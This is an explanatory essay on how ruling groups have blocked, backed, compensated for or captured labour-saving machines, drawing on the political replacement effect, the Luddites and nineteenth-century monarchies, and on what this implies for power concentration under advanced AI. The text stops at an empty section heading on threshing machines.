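# How elites respond to automation, and who would hold power under advanced AI

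## Elites, power and automation: the terms of the question

Automation is the use of machines to do work that people did before. Economists and historians have mostly studied its effects on wages and jobs. A smaller body of work examines why some rulers banned new machines while others sent soldiers to guard them, when employers and governments shared the gains, and who held more power once the machines were in wide use. Artificial intelligence has revived these questions because several companies are trying to build systems that could do most paid work. If they succeed, whoever owns or governs those systems may need much less from everyone else than earlier ruling groups did. Working out what the powerful would then do, or are already doing, requires a few distinctions that people often blur when they talk about "elites" and "power".

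### Four kinds of elite

An elite is a small group whose office, wealth or control of a key technology lets its decisions strongly affect many other people. Its members need not be talented, wicked or united, and with automation it is usually a mistake to assume unity. At least four kinds of elite have a stake in a new machine.

Office holders (ministers, generals, party leaders, senior officials) have power because of their posts, and lose most of it when they leave. Owners of wealth have power through assets such as land, factories and shares, and can keep it through a change of government if property law also survives. The makers of a technology decide what it can do and who gets to use it, sometimes while owning only a small share of the company. For AI, these are the founders, executives and some senior researchers of a handful of firms. Credentialed professions such as medicine and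 law hold their position because law or custom reserves certain work for people with the right qualifications. They are the borderline case, since a single solicitor is not an elite but a body that decides who may practise law comes close to being one.

If software could read hospital scans as well as a radiologist does, the hospital's owners would spend less on wages. Radiologists would lose work, and their profession would have good reason to insist that a doctor sign each report. The health minister would like the savings but fear a dispute with radiologists. The software firm would collect a fee per scan and could raise it later if no rival product existed. Some people would have conflicting interests, such as a radiologist who owns shares in the software firm.

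Older machines divided elites in the same way. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, notes in its overview *Extreme power concentration* that the printing press helped shift power from the church towards city merchants, and that factory machines shifted it from landowners to capitalists. It expects AI to have a similar effect, and argues that most powerful people today have an interest in preventing an extreme concentration of power, since they might lose out. Power is fairly widely spread today, with no country earning more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earning as much as 1%.

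### Power, income and leverage

Political theorists have long distinguished power over other people from the power to get things done, and the philosopher Adam Bales applies this distinction to AI in *AI takeover and human disempowerment* (2024). Roughly, one person has power over another to the extent that they can get the other to do things the other would not otherwise do. "Power to" is the capacity to undertake a broad range of actions, and Bales is most interested in the capacity to build a flourishing life. Power over someone need not reduce their power to act. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach who decides how the players train and where each one plays, with their consent and for their good. The coach has power over the players, who leave with more power to do what they want. Bales uses "domination" only for illegitimate power over others, and one plausible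 sign of illegitimacy is that the power-holder can disregard the interests of the people subject to that power.

Bales names two further kinds of loss. Incapacitation is the loss of "power to", meaning that people can no longer secure food and shelter, form social ties or make a meaningful life. Disenfranchisement is the loss of influence over where civilisation goes. Bales was writing about AI systems ruling over people and applied "disenfranchisement" to humanity as a whole, so rule by a human dictator with an army of machines would not count. If the term is extended to groups within humanity, it also covers a possibility that recurs in the debate about elites, which is that most people could be well fed, well housed and free in their daily lives but have no say in large decisions.

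Leverage is what a group can withhold or threaten (work, taxes, votes, military service, revolt) to make the powerful take account of it. It gives people without office or wealth some power over those above them. Income is the money a group receives. Leverage and income usually rise together, because workers whose absence would hurt their employer can ask for more pay, but one can change without the other.

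Suppose a city employs 500 tram drivers, and a strike by them would quickly bring it to a halt. The city buys driverless trams and, to avoid a dispute, pays each driver 10% more than their old wage to stay at home. The drivers now have more money and time, so their power to do things has grown. But if a later council halves the payment, they can no longer stop the city by striking, which was their strongest threat. They can still vote, protest and perhaps enforce a contract in court, and that may be enough to protect the payment.

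The payment could also continue for decades without changing this. Bales uses a definition of power that draws on the work of the political philosopher Philip Pettit, in which power over someone is the ability to control them, whether or not anyone uses it. A kind council that could halve the payment therefore has the same power over the drivers as a harsh one.

### Two effects of a machine, and four responses to it

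A labour-replacing technology does work that employers used to pay people for, while a labour-enhancing one makes people's work more valuable. Most big inventions do both, to different people. The spinning jenny took work from hand spinners, but its cheap yarn gave weavers more to do. Something similar is visible in freelance work now. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found demand shifting between services, with larger budgets and more hours for projects that involve AI. Other freelancers could still be getting fewer commissions, and OpenAI has an interest in a favourable interpretation because it sells the technology. The same tool can also go from enhancing labour to replacing it. A program that helps a programmer write twice as much code gives the programmer more leverage, because losing them would hurt the employer more. If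 the program later becomes able to work without a programmer, the programmer loses both that added leverage and any they had before.

An elite has broadly four options when faced with a new machine. It can block the machine by banning it, refusing it a licence or writing rules that reserve the work for people. Professions may do this to protect their fees, and rulers may do it because a useful innovation raises their chance of losing power, a tendency known as the political replacement effect. It can back the machine and suppress the opposition with police, courts or laws against strikes. It can back the machine and compensate the losers, as the city did with its tram drivers. Or it can take control of the machine by buying the firm, nationalising it, or deciding who may run the machine and for what purpose.

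Governments and firms combine these responses and switch between them as their fears change. Taking control is the hardest to recognise from outside, because it may be unclear who has captured whom. 80,000 Hours illustrates this with an invented scenario. The US government, worried about China, puts all American AI development under a council of officials and company executives. The leading company secures three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers. When the president later proposes to block that company's merger with a competitor, the council's economic models predict a collapse and the proposal fails. Although the office holders formally took over the technology, its makers gained control of much of the government. The scenario isn't evidence, but it shows why "the elite's response" is too coarse a description.

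Calls for delay are also hard to classify. Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, was prominent among industry figures asking for a slowdown on safety grounds. A slowdown that bound every firm equally would be a partial, temporary block, though an unusual one because people developing the technology were requesting it. If it restricted their competitors more, it would look more like taking control.

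### Why AI might differ from earlier machines

The water mill replaced hand milling and the printing press replaced scribes. Each took over one kind of work and left the rest to people, including governing, policing and fighting. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), by contrast, is AI that, with robots, can do nearly all paid work at least as well and as cheaply as people, including the work of soldiers, tax inspectors and department heads as well as factory workers.

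Automation affects who holds power because large undertakings have always needed large staffs. According to 80,000 Hours, the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon employs 1.5 million today. Leaders have to convince their staff that the work is good, or at least tolerable, because staff can resign, leak, work slowly or refuse an order. Seizing a government likewise requires some soldiers to join in and others to stand aside. An AI workforce would remove the need to persuade anyone. By default, automation also raises the capital share, the part of total income that goes to owners of productive assets. And governments would lose some of their selfish reasons for looking after citizens, who at present work better, pay more tax and rebel less when they are healthy and content.

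The effect on power depends heavily on how completely machines replace people. If an automated army still depends on 2,000 human technicians, those technicians may have more leverage than any regiment ever had. 80,000 Hours also lists ways power could stay spread out: more companies might reach the frontier, competition might make very capable models available to everyone, and AI might make direct democracy easier by working out what large numbers of people want. The timing is very uncertain. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the combined forecast gave even odds that AI could do all human tasks by 2047, but that it could automate all human occupations only by 2116. Because the two questions are nearly the same, the 69-year gap between the answers suggests that the respondents had no settled view.

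Measurements of what AI can do are firmer than the forecasts. By late 2026 AI could complete a large minority of certain freelance projects to a professional standard, but it could do few whole jobs. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real commissions, from ring designs to floor plans, and people judge whether each result is at least as good as the one a paid professional delivered. According to Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects when the index began in 2025 and on 15.8% by mid-2026. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a score of 41.3% for that model, released in November, about double the next best in its table. Such projects are self-contained, and Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, caution that a high score would not mean AI can do a profession's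 work from end to end. Tests on ordinary office work support their caution. When the research group Epoch AI gave models its own staff's tasks, the leading models met 65% of the criteria, but Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, judged that a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece. A follow-up, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models, including Fable 5.2, met the standard for employees. Automation has gone furthest inside the companies that build AI. Google said in April that AI generated 75% of its new code, subject to engineers' approval, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Anthropic's share was over 90% in September, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), which cites the company's stock-market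 filing. AI directs a smaller share of the work. Huamani reports that Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the company's model research and development in August, under human supervision, up from none in February.

These figures are only partly relevant to the argument about soldiers, officials and managers. AI seems to be worse at supervising work than at producing it. When the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to replace its human evaluators, the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people had passed 6.3%. It failed for much the same reason the AI workers did, since checking a design properly means opening the files in professional software and looking at them. That fits 80,000 Hours' suggestion that entry-level office jobs may go first, leaving organisations with a larger class of managers who oversee AI agents. Evidence on physical work is even thinner. Anthropic reports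 that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on a simulated robotics test, up from 27.6% for the previous model, but the test is far removed from the work of an infantry patrol.

### Shaping, resisting, benefiting

People who ask whether elites will "go along with" AI are usually asking three questions at once: whether elites will shape it, resist it or benefit from it. The first concerns who decides what gets built, who may use it and on what terms. Looking at who makes those decisions today partly answers it. The second concerns which of the four responses each kind of elite will choose. How elites responded to past machines is the best guide available, though an imperfect one if AI can replace the people who enforce an elite's decisions. The third is the hardest to answer because it depends on how economies and institutions would work after a change nobody has seen. It also depends on the measure used,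 since income, power over others, power to do things and leverage can move in different directions for the same person, and someone can gain in absolute terms while losing rank.

The answer to one of these questions doesn't determine the answer to another. The officials in the invented scenario shaped AI and lost power as a result. A medical association might fight diagnostic software and lose, yet members who had bought shares in the software's maker might end up better off than before. A landowner whose field happens to be next to a power station might grow rich from a data centre without having influenced anything. An elite can also support a machine because it expects to gain, and be wrong about how the machine will affect it.

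## Why rulers block some technologies and welcome others

In 1850 the United States had 14,518 km of railway track, Britain 9,797 km and Germany 5,856 km. The Russian empire had 501 km and the Habsburg empire 1,357 km. Both empires were poorer than Britain, which explains some of the gap. But both courts also treated the railway as a threat, even though it would have made their empires richer and they could have taxed the extra income.

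The economists Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development*, used these figures to argue against the common explanation that such delays happen because people who profit from an old technology keep out the new one. They pointed out that such people often fail. The Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s, had a great deal to lose but could not stop the factories. A group strong enough to ban a machine should also be strong enough to allow it and tax whoever uses it. Their example is a monopolist who also controls the government and faces a rival with a much better production method. If the monopolist is sure of keeping control, taxing the rival brings in more than the old monopoly did. The monopolist gains from blocking the rival only if the rival's success would threaten that control.

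Acemoglu and Robinson then built a general theory on this point in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2002; journal version 2006). In their model, rulers value power only for the income it brings. A ruler who loses power loses all future income, so even a modest rise in the risk of losing power can outweigh a certain rise in revenue. They called this the political replacement effect, after the economist Kenneth Arrow's observation that a monopolist gains less from an invention than a newcomer would, because the monopolist's new profits partly replace old ones.

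An emperor may block industry even when it would enrich the country by far more than the emperor stands to lose, because the future winners can't make a binding promise of compensation. Suppose they offer a generous pension for life. Once the emperor has given up power, they could save money by cancelling the pension, and the emperor could do nothing about it. The tram drivers whom a city paid to stay at home were in the same position, with an income but much less leverage. The emperor foresees this and refuses, so the country forgoes the gain. When old elites have accepted such promises, they have usually kept some power to enforce them. In the German empire after 1871, Prussia held 17 of the 58 votes in the upper chamber, enough for its landowners to stop most national laws they disliked.

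### The ruler's choice, step by step

In the model, each citizen produces an amount A, and the ruler takes a share of it in tax. The ruler decides whether to adopt a new technology that raises output from A to α times A and costs nothing to adopt. The cost of replacing the ruler is then drawn at random, and the citizens see it before deciding whether to replace the ruler. A replaced ruler gets nothing from then on. The successor also chooses whether to adopt the technology, and always does, because a ruler who has just taken office has only output to gain.

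Refusing a technology makes citizens more willing to replace the ruler, which they do when it leaves them better off. If the ruler has adopted the technology, citizens already have the higher output, so they want a change only if the country would gain from it for some other reason, such as the ruler's incompetence. If the ruler has refused, a change of ruler also brings them the technology, and they will accept some disruption to get it.

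Against this, it is harder to remove a ruler when nothing else has changed. The average cost of replacing the ruler, as a share of output, is μ after an innovation and γ times μ without one, and the actual cost is equally likely to fall anywhere within half a unit on either side. μ therefore measures incumbency advantage, meaning how secure the ruler is, and γ measures how much of that advantage innovation erodes. If γ is 2, innovation halves it. The ruler's chance of surviving is ½ + μ after adopting and ½ + γμ − (α − 1) after refusing, with 0 and 1 as the limits. As adopting also multiplies revenue by α, the ruler adopts when

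α × (½ + μ) ≥ ½ + γμ − (α − 1)

Suppose the technology raises output by 10%, so that α is 1.1, and that γ is 2.

| Incumbency advantage (μ) | Risk of removal after adopting | Risk of removal after refusing | Ruler's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 | Adopts |
| 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.30 | Adopts |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 | Blocks |
| 0.60 | 0 | 0 | Adopts |

The weakest ruler adopts because refusing is more dangerous. At μ = 0.15, adopting is slightly riskier than refusing, but the extra revenue just makes up for the risk. At 0.30, the ruler is perfectly safe as long as nothing changes, and a 10% rise in revenue doesn't justify a one-in-five chance of losing everything. At 0.60, nobody can remove the ruler in either case, so only the revenue matters. With these numbers, rulers block when μ is between about 0.17 and 0.41. The theory's central result is that weak rulers and very secure ones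 both adopt, while those in between block because they are secure now and adopting could change that. A higher γ always makes adoption less attractive.

The size of the gain also matters. Small improvements are the easiest to refuse, because citizens don't miss them much and the ruler gives up little revenue. If the technology raised output by 20% and γ were still 2, no ruler would block it, however secure or insecure. If it doubled output, no value of γ would lead to blocking, provided the incumbent was at least as strong as a typical challenger.

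The argument depends on γ being greater than 1, and Acemoglu and Robinson give several reasons why it might be. New technology may enrich people who then compete for power, as industry enriched factory owners. It may also make a ruler's knowledge out of date. A king with 12 battalions and 12 provinces, 3 of them restless, can put 4 battalions in each restless province if he knows which they are. If railways and factories change which provinces are restless and he can't identify the new ones, he has to spread his army evenly, with one battalion in each province. Finally, rulers who have lasted are likely to be well suited to existing conditions, and new conditions may suit somebody else.

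### Rents and foreign enemies

Many rulers also have income that a new technology doesn't increase, such as dues from serfs or rent from crown land. The more of it they have, the more they lose by losing office and the less they are tempted by an increase in taxable output. The ruler at 0.15 in the table adopted the technology by a narrow margin. If that ruler also had fixed rents, and valued income in the next period at nine tenths of income now, they would refuse the technology until tax revenue was nearly three times the rents. An educated workforce makes adoption more attractive, because it produces more with the machines and so raises the revenue from adopting them. But rulers may be reluctant to educate people if educated people are better at organising a revolt.

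In this version, rulers may eventually stop blocking new technologies. Rulers still lose power occasionally, and each successor adopts the technology the last ruler blocked. Output rises until the rents are small by comparison, and from then on no incumbent blocks new technology. Acemoglu and Robinson add that this may take a very long time.

A foreign enemy gives a ruler a reason to adopt a technology, because a richer country is harder to conquer. Suppose the enemy's chance of success is 50% without the technology and 45% with it. The range in which rulers block then shrinks from 0.17–0.41 to about 0.26–0.33. The ruler at 0.30 still blocks, so a serious threat from abroad makes adoption more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Acemoglu and Robinson conclude that stronger enemies make blocking less likely. In their formula, however, the effect levels off once the danger is serious, because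 a 10% rise in output then raises the ruler's chance of survival by 10% of its previous value, however powerful the enemy.

### Austria and Britain

The best evidence of a ruler's motives comes from Austria, where Emperor Francis I had the last word on every proposal for change until his death in 1835. He rejected plans for a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country". His officials had worried since the 1790s, after the French Revolution, that factories would create a revolutionary working class, and some wanted to keep the population on the land. The empire built its first steam railways after Francis died. The government didn't free the peasants from their remaining labour dues or promote industry with any energy until after the revolutions of 1848.

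It is much less clear that Francis held the economy back. WordDisk's encyclopaedia article *Economy of the Habsburg Monarchy* dates Austria's first sustained industrial growth to the 1820s, in the middle of his reign. There were also non-political reasons for Austria to industrialise slowly. According to ERIH's *On the Industrial History of Austria*, wood and mountain streams supplied enough energy in what is now Austria until the 1860s, when factories had to turn to coal. The economic historian John Komlos reconstructed the empire's industrial and mining output and found no marked change in the pace of growth around 1848, which is hard to explain if the old regime had greatly slowed the economy. David Good and Richard Rudolph came to similar conclusions.

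Cvrcek reopened the question in *Was the Industrial Revolution censored in Austria before 1848?* by looking beyond output. He tested 259 annual series from 1815 to 1875 for sudden breaks. Like Komlos, he found no convincing break around 1848 in production, prices or living standards, but he did find clear breaks in technical schooling and the press. The number of technical secondary schools rose from 9 to 31 in the decade after 1850, and the number of issues of scientific and technical periodicals roughly tripled. He then compared districts in Bohemia using steam engine surveys from 1841, 1847, 1851 and 1863, and found that steam power spread fastest in the districts that gained most from the freer flow of technical knowledge.

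This partly supports the theory. The old regime had censored the press and kept secondary schools to a classical curriculum to preserve public order, and Cvrcek's results suggest that these policies delayed the adoption of the steam engine. But the emperor who restored absolute rule in 1851 left the new technical schools open, even though he had good reason to fear another revolution. He had found either that he could tolerate them or that he couldn't close them.

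Britain is Acemoglu and Robinson's main example of a secure elite. Its landowners controlled Parliament when industry took off and didn't try to stop it. The House of Lords protected their interests until after 1906, many of them had money in trade, and they gave up power slowly, in the reforms of 1832, 1867 and 1884. The economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey stresses that the government was also ready to defend machines against the workers who broke them. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the landowners lost money from industrialisation but accepted it because their power was safe. The dates don't quite support this. Rents and land prices rose during the first half of the nineteenth century. Parliament didn't end the tariffs on imported grain until 1846, and rents and land prices didn't fall until the 1870s. Landowners were mostly getting richer while they could still have held back the factories,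 so economic self-interest would explain their behaviour just as well.

### Russia and Japan

In Russia, policy changed after a military defeat. Nicholas I came to the throne in 1825, during a revolt by army officers, and his government feared that railways and factories would bring discontented workers together in the cities. His finance minister objected that trains encouraged "frequent and useless travel". Then Britain and France defeated Russia in the Crimean War of 1853–56. Nicholas's successor, Alexander II, built railways on a large scale, freed the serfs and reformed the courts, and industry grew quickly. The old fears turned out to be reasonable, as industrial workers were prominent in the wave of strikes in 1902 and 1903 and in the revolution of 1905 that followed.

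Acemoglu and Robinson overstate how much Nicholas blocked. They write that Russia built only one railway in his reign, but a short line from St Petersburg to Tsarskoye Selo opened in 1837, and a line of about 650 km from St Petersburg to Moscow, which Nicholas himself ordered, opened in 1851. How much his caution slowed growth is also hard to tell. Alexander changed so much at once that the growth after 1856 could have come from the end of serfdom, which had tied workers to estates, as easily as from a friendlier attitude to machines. The Russian case does show fairly well that defeat changed the government's mind, as a court that had worried about passengers began to worry about supplying an army.

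Japan's rulers responded to the threat from foreign powers before they were defeated. The Tokugawa shogunate, a military government that depended on the great landowners, had kept foreign trade to a minimum. Britain's victory over China in 1842 and the arrival of an American fleet in Tokyo Bay in 1853 convinced much of the Japanese elite that the country had to industrialise or submit. The government that took power in the Meiji Restoration of 1868 industrialised the country while protecting its own power. It stripped the regional lords of their powers, left much of industry to a few wealthy families close to the state, and copied the Prussian constitution, with an upper house reserved largely for the ruling elite.

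The shogunate, which ruled Japan when the fleet arrived, began to modernise but then fell to its rivals, who took industrialisation further. The historian Philip Curtin thought the two sides were so alike that either would probably have followed the same policies. In the model, newcomers always adopt new technology, whether or not they face a foreign enemy. Japan therefore fits the model for two reasons, the foreign threat and the change of rulers, and it is hard to tell which explains its industrialisation.

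Rulers who modernise in response to a foreign threat can lose power as a result. The Ottoman sultan Selim III began reforming his army and taxes in the 1790s, largely from fear of Russia. He was right about the danger abroad, but in 1807 the janissaries, an old military corps, joined with religious judges and other established groups to depose him. His opponents came from the existing elite, not from a rising industrial class.

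### How well the theory fits

The theory succeeds partly because it is flexible. Nobody has measured μ or γ for Francis I or the Tokugawa shoguns, so Acemoglu and Robinson infer how secure a ruler was partly from what the ruler did. They first suggest that the Chinese and Ottoman rulers blocked change because they were secure and innovation threatened that security (a high γ), then argue that these rulers were not very secure. The timing of Germany's development is also a problem for the theory. On their account, Prussia's landowners opposed much industrial development until about 1850 and stopped once an alliance with industrialists had made them safe. But by 1850 Germany already had more than four times as much railway track as the Habsburg empire.

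More recent cases support some parts of the argument better than others. *Technological Change and Political Turnover* examines India's green revolution, the spread of high-yielding crops from the 1960s. It compares districts that were more and less suited to the new seeds and finds that the seeds helped farmers' opposition parties rise and weakened the dominance of the Congress party. That is good evidence that innovation can erode an incumbent's advantage. But Congress had promoted the seeds itself during a food shortage. Governments don't always foresee which inventions will hurt them, and they may have little choice when people are hungry.

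Ordinary economic self-interest may also play a part. Comin and Hobijn reasoned that if lobbies for old technologies block new ones, political institutions should matter most where a new technology has a predecessor to displace. They found this pattern in data on how technologies spread in different countries. A political elite may therefore ban a technology at the request of businesses it would hurt. This is in some tension with the claim that economic losers rarely matter, though it doesn't explain why the elite listens to them.

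### The queen and the knitting frame

The most familiar story of a ruler refusing a machine is probably about the English inventor William Lee. In the usual version, Lee was a clergyman who showed Elizabeth I a frame for knitting stockings in 1589, and she refused him a patent because the machine would turn her poor subjects into beggars. Acemoglu and Robinson retold the story in their 2012 book *Why Nations Fail* as an example of a monarch who feared the upheaval machines might bring.

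The historian Harte, in *William Lee's Knitting Invention*, found nothing in the surviving records from Lee's lifetime to connect him with the queen. The earliest record is a partnership agreement of 6 June 1600, in which George Brooke agreed to invest about £500 in the invention. Brooke's execution for treason in 1603 ended hopes for the partnership. Lee then asked the City of London for workrooms, joined the Weavers' Company in 1609, and by 1612 was in Rouen, setting up a firm to make stockings. A chronicler writing in 1607 dated the invention to 1589, changed the date to 1599 in 1615, and changed it back in 1618. Harte thinks Lee was probably never a clergyman.

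The queen first appears in a history of Nottinghamshire published in 1677, in which Lee or his brother demonstrates the frame to her. The detailed story of her refusal comes from Gravenor Henson's history of the knitting trade, printed in 1831. Henson relied on the memories of old stocking makers, one of whom had died when Henson was five. He was also a leader of the knitters and wanted the government to protect their wages, so a story about a queen who put the poor before a machine helped his case.

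Even in Henson's version, Elizabeth did not ban the frame. She refused to give Lee money or a monopoly on making everyone's stockings, at a time when Parliament was complaining about the monopolies she had granted to courtiers. Lee could still use the frame, and evidently tried to. It spread after his death. *Framework Knitting in England to 1700* (2024) cites an estimate of 700 frames in England in 1669 and 8,000 or 9,000 by 1714. If John Aubrey, a collector of gossip, is right, the English government had made it a felony to export a frame by the 1650s.

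The story can't establish what Elizabeth thought or whether her policy delayed mechanical knitting. Even if it were true, it wouldn't be a clear case of the political replacement effect, because a ruler can pity the unemployed without fearing them. It is useful evidence about 1831, when a spokesman for knitters wanted readers to believe that a good monarch had once taken their side. Francis I is a much better example of a ruler who refused a machine out of fear for the throne.

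### What the theory implies for AI

The theory predicts that rulers whom nobody can remove will adopt AI, and so will governments that voters would punish for falling behind. Foreign rivals are another reason to adopt it, and competition between American and Chinese developers now gives at least two governments that reason. The theory predicts hesitation from rulers who are neither impossible to remove nor easily voted out, and who have no dangerous rival abroad. These rulers are safe enough today, are unsure how they would fare in a changed society, and live largely on land or minerals that AI would not make much more valuable.

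The number of such rulers would depend partly on how much AI adds to output. A nervous government can do without a technology worth an extra 1% a year. If AI raised output as much as its developers expect, hardly any ruler in the basic model would have a reason to block it, unless income from other sources was large. Blocking may also be harder than it was for Francis I, who could stop a railway by withholding his signature. A government can refuse permission for a data centre, but its citizens may still use a model that runs abroad.

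AI may also not threaten incumbents in the way that railways did. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that an innovation never makes the ruler safer. If AI helped a government to read private messages, predict protests and eventually employ fewer police, γ could fall below 1, and the ruler would not have to choose between revenue and safety. Most governments would probably find that some uses of AI strengthen them and others strengthen their opponents. A sensible response would be to adopt technology selectively. Prussia did so in the early 19th century, when it encouraged industries with military uses and gave others little help, and Meiji Japan did so by keeping its industrialists closely tied to the government. A worried ruler today could buy AI for the army and the tax office and license only a few trusted firms to offer it to the public.

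The model also contains no dangerous inventions. Adoption is free and makes everyone more productive, so every refusal is a loss to society by definition. In the model, a government that delayed an AI system for fear of a serious accident would look the same as one that delayed it to stay in office. Outside observers might also have trouble telling them apart in practice, since a government trying to stay in office would have good reason to cite the risk of accidents.

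The model's most problematic assumption is that all citizens gain alike. Each produces A, so each produces more when A rises, and nobody loses a job. Refusing a technology is therefore very dangerous for a weak ruler, because citizens want it and will change rulers to get it. If AI mainly replaces labour, many citizens may want it blocked. A government facing a close election could then gain votes by blocking it, while a secure one could let it in and ignore the complaints. Mechanised weaving divided citizens in this way. Some handloom weavers broke the machines that factory owners bought, and governments that welcomed the machines had to decide what to do about the weavers.

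## Why states and employers backed machines against workers

In 1812 the British government sided with the owners of the machines, making it a capital crime to break a stocking frame and sending thousands of soldiers into the textile districts. Earlier governments had been less committed to the owners. In the 1550s Parliament had banned the gig mill, a machine for finishing woollen cloth. The best-known explanation of the change comes from Carl Benedikt Frey's book *The Technology Trap* (2019).

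Frey starts with rulers' fear of unrest. Craft guilds opposed machines that would make their members redundant, and rulers had little to gain from provoking them. According to FEPS's *Automation a boon or bane for workers* (2020), a think tank's review of Frey's book, the ruling class usually sided with workers and banned machines that threatened to replace them. *Automation and its enemies*, by Frey and Rahbari, reports that a number of European cities banned automatic looms for this reason in the 17th century. This resembles the political replacement effect, except that the danger to rulers comes from the people machines harm rather than the people they enrich.

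On Frey's account, Britain changed because people who made their money from trade and manufacturing gained influence in Parliament. An online *Book review* of his work identifies the turning point as the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which strengthened Parliament against the Crown. Merchants and manufacturers had more use for spinning machines than landowners did. Trade and war then gave other members of the elite a reason to agree with them, since a country that held back its industry might fall behind its rivals. Lancashire magistrates made this argument after riots against cotton machinery in 1779, resolving that destroying the machines would only move them abroad.

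Frey's remaining premise is that workers had no vote, so they could petition or riot but could not remove the politicians who ignored them. Craftsmen had no vote in 1600 either, when rulers were supposedly taking their side. The lack of a vote therefore can't explain why the government changed sides, though it helps explain why ministers risked little by doing so.

It also matters for the book's warning that voters today who lose from a technology in the short run may block it, and so give up the long-run gains. This is the "trap" in the book's title. In *The robot revolution is here. Prepare for workers to revolt*, Frey (2019) points out that people who dislike a machine no longer need to use violence, because they can vote. Frey and Rahbari mention a 2017 survey in which 85% of Americans favoured restricting machines to hazardous work.

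### What the Luddites wanted

The Luddites named themselves after Ned Ludd, an apprentice knitter who, according to the story, flattened the workings of his frame with a hammer after a complaint about his stockings. *Engines of Mischief* (Randall, 2006) describes three regional Luddite movements with rather different grievances.

The Nottinghamshire knitters, who started the machine-breaking, mostly objected to how employers were using an old machine, the knitting frame. They worked in their villages for hosiers, merchants who paid them by the piece, and they paid weekly rent on their frames even when there was no work. They wanted the prices that 139 hosiers had agreed to in 1805 and an end to "cut-ups", cheap stockings cut from a flat piece of cloth and sewn up the back. Hosiers made these on wide frames, which women and apprentices could work with little training. Knitters had long used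 wide frames for other goods without dispute. When men attacked a hosier's house at Bulwell in November 1811, they smashed his wide frames and furniture but left his ordinary frames alone. They claimed legal authority because they believed a charter from Charles II allowed them to destroy frames that made "spurious articles".

In Yorkshire, croppers objected to the machine itself. They finished woollen cloth with hand shears, and the shearing frame would end their trade, so they told owners to take the frames down. Cotton weavers in Lancashire and Cheshire also objected to steam looms, but the attacks there became mixed with food riots and radical politics. The harvests of 1810 and 1811 had been poor, and a trade dispute that grew out of the war with Napoleon had closed American ports to British ships.

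Many of these workers had first sought help from Parliament or their employers. The croppers relied on old laws regulating the wool trade, including the ban on gig mills, but large manufacturers campaigned against those laws and Parliament repealed them in 1809. The knitters had more success with their employers. In March 1811 a meeting of Nottingham hosiers recommended the old prices, and the agreement seems to have held over the summer. It broke down in the autumn, as did another in the winter, because nobody could bind the hosiers who refused to sign, and those who paid the full price had to compete with those who didn't.

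The knitters therefore asked Parliament to regulate the trade for everyone. Their leader, Gravenor Henson, who later published the story of Queen Elizabeth and the knitting frame, thought that only the disciples of Adam Smith opposed them. There were enough of these opponents to defeat the bill in the House of Lords in July 1812, and Lord Sidmouth hoped that nobody would bring such a principle before the House again.

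### The act, the troops and the trials

By then Parliament had acted against the frame-breakers. FEPS dates the first death penalty for destroying machinery to 1769, but a separate 1788 law covered stocking frames and set a maximum sentence of 14 years' transportation. In February 1812 the Home Secretary, Richard Ryder, told the Commons that Luddism bordered on insurrection. Another supporter of the new bill thought peace would be "cheaply purchased by the forfeiture of a few lives". Lord Byron and a few other peers objected.

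The bill became law on 20 March as the *Act for the more exemplary Punishment of Persons destroying or injuring* stocking and lace frames, and was to run until March 1814. It imposed the death penalty for breaking a frame, or for forcing entry to a house to break one. Anyone who kept another person's frame at home had to report damage to the owner within 24 hours and go before a magistrate within 48, or risk prison. Most knitters rented their frames, so this requirement forced them to act as witnesses against their neighbours.

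The town clerk of Nottingham had warned ministers that his informers would stop talking if their evidence could get a man hanged. Randall judges that the act was as useless for prosecutions as the 1788 law, although the threat of hanging and the extra troops quietened the region. The Nottinghamshire court that met in March had to use the old law because the offences predated the new one. It sentenced five men to transportation and acquitted the rest.

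Frey puts the number of troops sent against the Luddites at 12,000, more than Wellington took to the Peninsular War in 1808. Macmillan's *The English Luddites and Machine Breaking* turns this into a claim that Britain had more soldiers facing the Luddites than fighting Napoleon on the continent at the time. That is wrong, because Wellington's army had grown several times larger by 1812.

In Yorkshire the decisive resistance to the Luddites came from the mill owners. William Cartwright fortified his mill at Rawfolds and kept soldiers there every night. In April, he and the soldiers beat off a large attack, mortally wounding two attackers. Later that month Luddites shot dead another prominent owner, William Horsfall. According to the journalist O'Hare, courts at York tried more than 60 men in January 1813, juries acquitted 30, and 14 were hanged on a single day. Three others had already been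 hanged for Horsfall's murder. None of these men were hanged under the act of 1812, which covered only the hosiery and lace trades. Prosecutors used older laws against murder, burglary and attacks on mills.

The Luddites won some concessions, so Frey is a little harsh when he writes that all they achieved was to make the government send a bigger army. Some hosiers raised the prices they paid for work, and by early April 1812 most of the small finishing shops that had bought shearing frames had either dismantled them or lost them to Luddite attacks. Many of those small masters had bought the frames reluctantly, to keep up with richer competitors. A cotton firm at Middleton gave up its power looms after two attacks, reportedly because it couldn't get insurance. But croppers couldn't take a fortified mill with soldiers inside, and as long as the big mills ran, the small masters would eventually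 have to use the machines too.

Frey's account of political influence fits these events well. The owners of the large mills had led the campaign against the old wool laws, and in Nottingham hosiers sat with civic officials on a secret committee that offered £2,000 in rewards. Fear of unrest predicts the government's response less reliably. Ministers in 1812 were badly frightened, and by Frey's logic they should have made some concession to the craftsmen. Instead, they repressed the craftsmen because they were frightened and had the soldiers to do it. Whether a ruler gives way to a crowd seems to depend at least as much on the forces available as on how frightened the ruler is.

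### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

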